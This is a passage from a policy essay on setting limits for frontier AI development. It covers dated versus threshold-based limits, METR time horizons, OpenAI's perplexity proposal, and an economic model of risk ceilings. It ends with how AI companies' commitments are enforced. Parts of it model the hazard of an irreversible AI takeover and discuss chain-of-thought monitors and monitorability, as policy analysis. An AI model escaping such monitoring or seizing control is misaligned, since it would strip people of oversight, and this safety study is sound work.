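| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 13 times | 2 working weeks | July 2028 |

All three trends come from the same measurements. If the legislature chose the middle one and wrote September 2027 into law, the limit would start seven months late if the fastest trend held and more than ten months early if the slowest did. The recent fit may describe the present better than the longer one, but it uses data from fewer models, so one unusual release can shift it.

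The measurements are also uncertain. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, made with an older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The interval is so wide because few of the tasks are long. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data. For this reason, when METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

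Errors in the measured capability level affect a forecast date less than errors in the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A starting point 20 per cent lower would delay the dates in the table by only one to two months.

In November METR published results from a new set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical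 arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes long to confirm. A model could therefore reach a capability threshold based on checkable tasks well before it can choose a good research direction.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

AI forecasters have moved their predicted dates by more than a year in both directions. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers early in 2027. By December 2025 their revised model put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had, mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland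 and Halstead moved their estimates earlier by more than a year.

The dates kept moving earlier in the autumn, when METR reported on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team had not expected a large speed-up either.

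Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research. He reports that the length of real task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam and METR may both be right about what they measured, since real work is messier than a benchmark. But someone choosing a date has to decide whether the danger depends on progress on benchmarks or progress in real work.

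A date written into law in April 2025, December 2025 or November 2026 would have reflected the forecast current at the time. Passing a law can easily take longer than the forecasts took to reverse direction.

### Disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold doesn't require a forecast, but people can still disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. The report's estimate of a twofold speed-up has an interval from about 1.3 to 3. If a policy set its limit at twofold, honest people could read the same report and disagree about whether the limit applied. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions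 about risk, so outsiders cannot settle the question for themselves.

A general index of ability has a different weakness, because a model can score higher than others and still be unable to do the job. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of its employees, although two of the six top the index. A handover of tasks that depended on the index might therefore come too soon. This weakness matters less for a limit on dangerous uses, because a model that fails as an employee can still be good enough at one harmful task.

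### OpenAI's proposed limits

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly too easy by the time of GPT-4. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, therefore proposed that developers define shared limits partly by a measure that stays informative as models improve.

The measure is perplexity. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on how much probability it gave to the tokens that really came next. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

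L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and the perplexity is e to the power L. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. The text has to be absent from the training data, or the model could score well from memory. OpenAI uses its own internal code.

Pachocki links the scores to abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column below converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

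| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear in the next range of scores. He thinks models might produce a run of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, like the recent run in mathematics, and progress on monitoring would probably not keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it.

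A perplexity limit, like a date, marks a point on a scale without showing how dangerous AI systems will be at that point. Its advantage over a date is that developers reach it sooner if progress speeds up and later if it stalls.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in their essay on human control. Their limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Pachocki's example of a sufficient achievement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal needs one measurement to decide when development stops and another to decide when it can resume. If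 developers decide when they are confident enough to raise a limit, the company closest to that limit will gain the most from being confident.

Pachocki has so far named neither a first limit nor a starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute and would have a qualified public agency set them, but he proposes no values.

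### Objections to perplexity

The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Later training can make a model much more capable without improving its score, and so can letting it reason at length before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges this. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models made great progress in that time. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. Adopting such a limit now would also give developers a reason to shift their effort from pre-training to the stages it doesn't cover. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity together with other evaluations.

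thezvi also doubts that the scores explain as much as Pachocki suggests. Perplexity fell as mathematical ability rose, but nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes partly from the way the company measured it. Researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

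Log-perplexities are hard to compare across companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total logarithmic loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has suggested reporting scores that way. The choice of text also matters, because a model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code.

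Nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor, either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. A fall in log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 per cent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only 15 per cent if it were 0.30. As models approach the floor, a small change in the score may mean more, and a sensible limit becomes harder to set.

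Diario TI reports that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. Microsoft worked around this by testing its own MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same text split into the same tokens, and published a log-perplexity of 0.819. If OpenAI gave the text to every competitor, however, some might train on it, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate their scores. An independent body could hold the text and run the tests instead.

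Despite these problems, Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. Lawmakers have so far used compute as a stand-in for capability, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year. Perplexity has the advantage of reflecting those gains, at least when they occur in pre-training. thezvi notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but hasn't named a specific measure.

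### A ban until 2050

Sometimes nobody can measure the danger. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. He argued that a conscious machine might suffer and that, because people can copy software easily, a single mistake could multiply suffering on an enormous scale.

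No agreed test shows whether a machine is conscious. A threshold would therefore give little protection, since developers could cross it many times, possibly causing harm with each copy, before anyone noticed. A date requires no such test, and it places the burden of this uncertainty on researchers, who must wait, rather than on machines that might otherwise suffer.

Metzinger did not claim to know that 2050 would be the right year. He wanted research during the ban to work out which systems could suffer, so that the restrictions could be refined. The ban, which no government has adopted, might then end early, continue after 2050 or narrow to particular kinds of system. Part of the measurement problem remains, because somebody has to decide which projects "knowingly risk" consciousness. A strict reading might cover much of modern AI research, while a loose one could allow nearly every laboratory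 to say it saw no risk.

Pachocki can measure his number precisely, but it is uncertain how that number relates to danger. Metzinger describes a danger clearly but has no number for it. Abilities such as helping a novice make a weapon can be tested, though imperfectly, and for these it may be best to use a date and a test together.

### Combining the two

A limit can start on a set date or when a model crosses a threshold, whichever comes first. Anthropic's original 2023 policy took this approach to testing, promising to evaluate a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. A test would come sooner if compute grew quickly, and would still be due within three months if someone misjudged the compute.

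A restriction can also end on a date or when safeguards are ready, whichever comes later. Anthropic's delay until at least January has this form.

A simple example shows which errors each combination reduces. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive in month 12, 24 or 36, and a legislature chooses month 24 as its date. A test detects the ability on time in 80 per cent of cases and a year late in the rest. For the end of a restriction, suppose that safeguards are equally likely to be ready in month 12, 24 or 36, and that a test of readiness is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise passes them a year too soon. The average errors, in months, are:

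| Trigger | Limit starts too late | Limit starts too early | Limit ends too early | Limit ends too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test alone | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Whichever comes first | 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Whichever comes later | 5.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |

Starting a limit at a set date or when a test is met, whichever comes first, cuts the average delay in protection from 2.4 months with the test alone to 0.8, but adds an average of four months of unnecessary restriction. Ending a limit at whichever comes later has the same benefit and the same drawback. Using "whichever comes later" for the start and "whichever comes first" for the end gives the worst protection in the table. If the test were perfect, adding a date would only cause unnecessary restriction, so the case for a date is stronger when the test is less reliable.

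The example assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the date. In practice, a developer may influence the test, and combining it with a date then has a further benefit. If a limit starts at the earlier of the two events, a developer that manipulates the test can delay the limit only until the date. If a restriction ends at the later of the two, nobody gains by declaring the safeguards ready before the date, although they might still gain by doing so afterwards.

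The Bank of Canada used the opposite rule, under which a promise ended at a set date or when conditions changed, whichever came first. In April 2009 it said that it would keep its interest rate at 0.25 per cent until the end of June 2010, on condition that the outlook for inflation did not change. The recovery came sooner than expected, so the Bank withdrew the promise in April 2010 and raised its rate on 1 June. This rule suited the Bank because it most wanted to avoid holding rates low for too long, but for a limit on a dangerous AI system, ending too early is usually the worse mistake.

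A "whichever comes later" rule can also make a temporary restriction permanent if the safeguards never pass the test. The drafters can add a final date on which the restriction ends even if the safeguards haven't passed, but developers could then just wait for that date. Otherwise the drafters have to name someone who can lift the restriction, and that person will face the same pressure the commitment was meant to protect against.

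## Promising both a cap on risk and a cap on delay

A restriction that lasts until safeguards are ready may last so long that a rival overtakes the country that imposed it. A government might therefore want to promise both a risk ceiling, which caps the estimated chance of catastrophe per month, and a development deadline, which caps how many months late any capability milestone may arrive compared with unrestricted development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out the conditions under which a regulator can promise both before knowing how productive safety research will be. A short delay makes later models much safer if the research is productive, but meeting the same ceiling could take years if it is not.

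### Four options for American regulation

Gan starts from proposals published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which has four options:

- A temporary pause would stop all improvement of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of compute would reserve, for example, 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable.
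- A lag would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
- A risk ceiling would cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1 per cent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk.

The AI Futures Project would use the pause as a stopgap, then adopt either the minimum shares or the lag, and move to the ceiling once assessors were ready. It considers a well-run ceiling the best of the four. Under the minimum shares, it wants companies to publish the results and most of the code from work counted as safety research, because a regulator could not easily tell such work from capability research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be funding advances that its competitors could copy.

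The figure of 1 per cent comes from an example. Suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time. Suppose also that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent. A 40 per cent risk spread over three companies and 18 months is about 1 per cent per company per month. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, the average monthly risk per company would have to be below 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40 per cent.

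The AI Futures Project worked out these proposals in about a week and says it is highly uncertain about the numbers. It calls a 1 per cent limit "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody can yet measure the risk that the ceiling would limit. A METR risk report based on information from several AI companies contains no numerical estimates. Under the proposal, the government would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. Averaging would reduce the effect of one assessor's mistake, but not of a mistake they all made. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press the assessors to judge their models safe.

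### State hazard and step hazard

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe occurs, provided people have avoided it so far. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

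Gan divides the danger into two parts, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping a model at some level of capability running, and people face more of it with every month that passes. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A slowdown therefore reduces the total danger only if it brings some other benefit, such as better safety research.

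### The model

Gan follows one AI laboratory, which divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Four equations describe what happens:

Compute: K = K₀e^(Gt)

Capability: dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Safety knowledge: dS/dt = a × σ(F) × y(s)

Hazard: λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

In the first, t is the number of months since AI fully automated coding, K₀ is the compute the laboratory had at that point, and G is the rate at which compute grows. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months.

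Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 when AI outperforms the top experts. Its growth rate depends on the compute used for capability research, which is the share x times the total K. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the growth rate. The factor φ(F) measures how much the laboratory's own models speed up the research, and it grows tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

S is the stock of safety knowledge. It grows faster when safety research gets a larger share of compute, s, but with diminishing returns, which y(s) describes. Raising the share from the usual 5 per cent to 100 per cent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The known function σ(F) describes how opportunities for safety research vary with capability, and it is constant in the main scenario. The productivity of safety research, a, is unknown.

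The last equation gives the monthly hazard, λ. The state hazard of a model is h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability gained is k(F). Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both by e^(−S), so each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

Nobody has measured *a*, the productivity of safety research, so Gan chooses a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 per cent, assuming its regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start. At this value, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Every productivity below is relative to this value, so 0.5 means that research produces half as much knowledge. These numbers depend on one group's judgements and would change with them.

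The scenario's ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month over 18 months, passing the ceiling in month 13. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

The deadline allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. The same deadline applies to every milestone, since a rival could overtake the laboratory at any of them. The rival never acts in this model, so it cannot speed up, hold back or steal an AI system. Gan treats competition in a separate paper.

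### Is there enough time?

Gan's main test takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 takes 5.8 halvings.
3. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole cut takes 17.2 months.
4. Development may last 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
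5. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

In general, if R is the ceiling, T₀ the time development takes at full speed and L the permitted delay, the condition is

a ≥ ln(h(1)/R) / [σ × y(1) × (T₀ + L)]

If a regulator cannot rule out that productivity is below this level, it cannot guarantee that it will keep both promises, whether it pauses development, slows it down or changes the order of research. The test is lenient because it gives safety research all the compute for the full 30 months, which leaves none for developing the model.

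The same formula shows how the required productivity changes with each promise:

| Ceiling per month, whole industry | 6 months' delay | 12 months' delay | 24 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.049 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.025 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Making the ceiling twice as strict requires halving the danger once more, which takes 2.9 more months of research at the fitted productivity. This assumes that a month of research always removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. If researchers solve the easy problems first, later halvings will take longer, and a strict ceiling will need much more time than the table shows.

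The result also depends on the 75 per cent figure. Gan cites a group of forecasters who in 2022 put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 per cent. In Gan's checks, a lower probability leaves the required productivity at 0.57, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. A regulator that kept the ceiling at 0.0492 and believed the full-speed risk was 10 per cent would need a productivity of only about 0.21.

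### Learn, then replay

Gan constructs a policy called learn-then-replay to show that a laboratory can keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its models. It then follows the original development path exactly a year late.

The policy works because compute keeps growing during the wait. After a year the laboratory has four times as much, so it can repeat the original research with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50. It can use the other 87.5 per cent for safety research for the remaining 18 months.

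This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. The policy needs more than the minimum of 0.57 mainly because the minimum leaves out step hazard. When the laboratory takes its last step at full pace, step hazard doubles the danger, so the danger must be halved once more. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

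At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with 75 per cent at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity. If research were less productive, full speed would be more dangerous, with a 93.5 per cent chance of catastrophe at half the fitted value.

Customers pay for this safety because they get less compute and wait longer for better models. Gan measures the loss as a share of the value that customers would have received at full speed:

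| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at fitted productivity | Loss over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

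If a regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the version in the last row has the smallest loss. Better evidence about safety research would therefore cut customers' five-year loss from 13 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The five-year loss of 13 per cent understates the first policy's drawbacks. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months. The percentage is small because Gan expects services to become far more valuable later, with five years at full speed worth almost 14 times as much as two. Gan also assumes that the laboratory's compute grows at the same rate under any rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth, and without the growth the replay would take a much larger share of its compute. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share for customers partly so that companies can keep earning revenue.

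The policy would also be hard to keep to. It is strictest when the danger is lowest, since the hazard is about 0.002 a month at the start of the learning year and falls from there. Managers would have to turn away every customer for a year, while seeing little wrong, to prevent a danger that comes almost entirely from models they have not yet built.

Finally, learning first works only if what researchers learn from today's models also protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of development, learn-then-replay would need a productivity of 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value.

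### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is greatest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario an early pause is better. For a short pause, the hazard saved per month is

v = mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still to come and w is the state hazard of the current model. At the start, with the usual share of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. As development proceeds, less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent, and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running. By month 16 a further month of pause does more harm than good.

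Gan then tests the argument for waiting by comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research moves to safety research. In the main scenario, pausing at once reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. Starting at once remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. Waiting helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and half of the early knowledge is also lost. The best start is then in month 9, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for starting at once.

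A ceiling on the hazard further limits when a pause can start, because a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach. Under the assumptions that favour waiting, no 12-month pause of this kind keeps the hazard below 0.0492. With a ceiling of 0.15, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the hazard within the limit. If the laboratory starts earlier, too much of the knowledge fades before the most dangerous models arrive, and if it starts later, the hazard has already passed the ceiling. A regulator that promised such a pause would have about ten weeks to begin it.

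### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

A rule that fixes shares of compute also fixes the dates of capability milestones, because the equation for capability does not include safety knowledge or the productivity of safety research. If safety research goes worse than expected, the milestones arrive on the same dates but with more danger. Under a ceiling on monthly hazard, the hazard stays fixed and the delay grows instead.

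Gan compares this with a result about regulating companies whose costs the government does not know, from Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. If the government taxes pollution, companies reduce it until removing another tonne would cost more than the tax. The government then knows the cost of the last tonne removed but not how much pollution will remain. If it sets a quota, it knows the amount of pollution but not the cost. Weitzman's approximate formula for the expected advantage of setting a price is

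Δ = V(c − b) / (2c²)

V is the variance of the unknown shift in costs, c is how steeply the cost of an additional unit rises with quantity, and b is how steeply its benefit falls. When b is larger than c, a mistake in the quantity does more harm than a mistake in the cost, so the government should set a fixed quantity.

Applied loosely to AI, this suggests fixing whichever of risk and delay becomes sharply more harmful as it increases. Each additional percentage point of catastrophe risk adds the same expected harm. A delay may do little harm until a rival catches up and a great deal afterwards, which favours fixed dates while a rival is close behind. An international agreement would weaken that argument. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could gain years or even decades, which would also give assessors time to learn how to estimate risk.

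In Gan's simulations the two kinds of rule diverge quickly as safety research becomes less productive. The fixed shares here are 7.7 per cent for capability research and 25 per cent for safety. Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 per cent risk:

| Productivity of safety research | Fixed shares: delay | Fixed shares: risk | Ceiling: delay | Ceiling: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
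| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 64% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The ceiling does badly even in the first row, and in the other two it leaves more risk than no regulation. In these simulations the laboratory slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, so it may spend many months with the hazard close to the limit. The increase above 75 per cent depends on the rescaling. If Gan leaves the hazards unchanged, full speed at half the fitted productivity carries a 93.5 per cent risk, and the ceiling reduces it to 88 per cent with a delay of almost 33 months.

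Learn-then-replay meets the same ceiling with the same 12-month delay, but at the fitted productivity the risk is 2 per cent instead of 64. A monthly ceiling therefore does little to limit total risk. Over 30 months, a hazard of 0.0492 a month could add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe without exceeding the ceiling. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. A regulator could also combine the ceiling with a minimum share for safety research, so that the laboratory learns before it comes near the limit.

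If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with dangerous models. A lag on the models used for research raises it by about 17 points, since most of the added time comes late. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by almost 5 points, because compute accumulates during the pause and the laboratory later moves through the most dangerous levels of capability faster. That benefit depends on the assumption that a fast step in capability is no more dangerous than a slow one, but many people who worry about pauses fear that unused compute will lead to a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ends.

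### A limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator never learns how productive safety research is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that adjusts its limit as it learns about the technology. People in the model learn by doing, because wider use reveals the technology's effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can reverse an increase in scale, and learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

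The technology is either good or harmful. A company decides how far to scale it up in each period, and may know more than the regulator. The company puts less weight on the harms than society does, or gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well. The regulator could tax or restrict the company in ways that depend on scale and time.

The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets each cap at the scale it would choose, using only its own information, if it were in charge, and the company may always go slower.

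For example, suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which is worth 10 a year, and otherwise does harm of 20 a year. The example covers two years, and waiting through the first will reveal whether the technology is good or harmful. Releasing it at once is worth 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 2 to society on average, while waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. A company that counts only half the harm values immediate release at 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 8 and waiting at 7, so it would release at once. The speed limit forbids release in the first year and allows it in the second if the technology turns out to be good.

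Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in their model gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however biased it is toward the technology. A company may stay below the limit because it has learned something discouraging or wants to see more evidence first. Since the company is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes it hesitate would worry society at least as much. The regulator can therefore let the company choose to go slower without knowing its reasons.

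Their second theorem concerns time inconsistency. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit is one the regulator will still want to follow later. In the example, a regulator using this rule still wants to do in the second year what it announced in the first. If it had instead promised to allow release in the second year whatever the news, it would want to break that promise 30 per cent of the time.

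The theorem uses a fairly weak test of whether a regulator would want to keep a rule. A rule passes if, at every later point, no alternative would be at least as good against every possible company and better against some. A regulator with a firm opinion about the company it faces might still want to change course. The company in the model also chooses only the scale of the technology, not how much to spend on safeguards, so the model leaves out the flood plain problem, where people prepare less because they expect the government to give in.

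Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to include time spent making a technology safer. A harmful technology can now become good, but at a lower rate when its scale is larger. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But because the limit changes with the evidence, it gives nobody a date to plan around and cannot guarantee that development will stay within a year of its original schedule. To calculate the limit, the regulator also needs to know how likely the technology is to be harmful and how large the harm would be. Nobody can yet estimate these quantities for a risk ceiling either.

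In the mathematical model, a company that exceeds the speed limit pays an infinite fine, so no company exceeds it. Gan likewise assumes that the laboratory follows whatever rule the regulator sets. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

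## What makes a commitment binding, and how AI developers have kept theirs

Real penalties are finite, and a company pays them only if somebody catches it. If money is all that matters to a developer, it will keep a promise when

q × D ≥ G

where G is its gain from breaking the promise, D is its loss if caught, and q is the chance of being caught. Suppose a company could earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before the promised safeguards are ready. If outsiders would notice one such breach in four, the loss has to be at least $2 billion to deter it. With an even chance of detection, $1 billion is enough.

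Laws, contracts and deposits mostly increase what a company loses if it is caught breaking a commitment, while inspectors increase the chance that it is caught. A company can also hand the decision to someone who would not gain from breaking the commitment.

### Laws and independent bodies

A statute lets a public authority punish a breach. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even if every breach were detected, the fine would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the developer. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Times Leader.

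The law also enforces only what a company chooses to write down. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its main safety policy. A company that does this can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that a court may enforce.

How tightly a law binds developers depends largely on who can go to court and on what grounds. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches writes that the draft would have let only the Department of Commerce ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law that Amodei proposed in November would give regulators much wider power to block models. Legislatures can also amend or postpone a statute before it takes effect.

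Courts may also enforce voluntary promises indirectly. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges in negligence cases often ask what similar companies normally do. If most developers promise a safeguard and then use it, the law may come to expect it of all of them. An injured person could then sue a developer that left it out, even one that had promised nothing. But this remedy comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

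Delegation takes a decision away from the person who will be tempted to break the commitment. Many governments did this when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. AI companies have tried milder versions. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the approval of two state attorneys general to restructure. It agreed with California's attorney general that a safety committee of its nonprofit board could halt the release of a model, even if the model was within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The attorney general can enforce the agreement, but the committee depends on the company's staff for most of its information.

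In 2023, Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. But Anthropic also gave a large enough majority of shareholders the power to change the trust without the trustees' consent. A central bank is better protected, since a government that wants to overrule it usually has to change the law in public.

### A dated limit in a labour contract

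Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States have a six-year contract that limits automation until 30 September 2030. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed it with the United States Maritime Alliance, which represents the employers. The contract bars these employers from using fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. They may introduce other new technology only under rules that protect jobs and staffing.

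The previous contract had a similar ban, and the union's members could see for themselves whether employers kept to it. In June 2024 the union broke off negotiations over a new contract because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks, which the union called a violation. When the old contract expired that autumn, dockworkers struck for three days. The two sides settled wages first, then automation in January 2025, and almost 99 per cent of voting union members approved the contract the next month.

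In the formula, both q and D are high. The people who would lose their jobs work beside the machines, so they are likely to notice a breach. They can take a dispute to arbitration while the contract runs, and close the ports when it ends.
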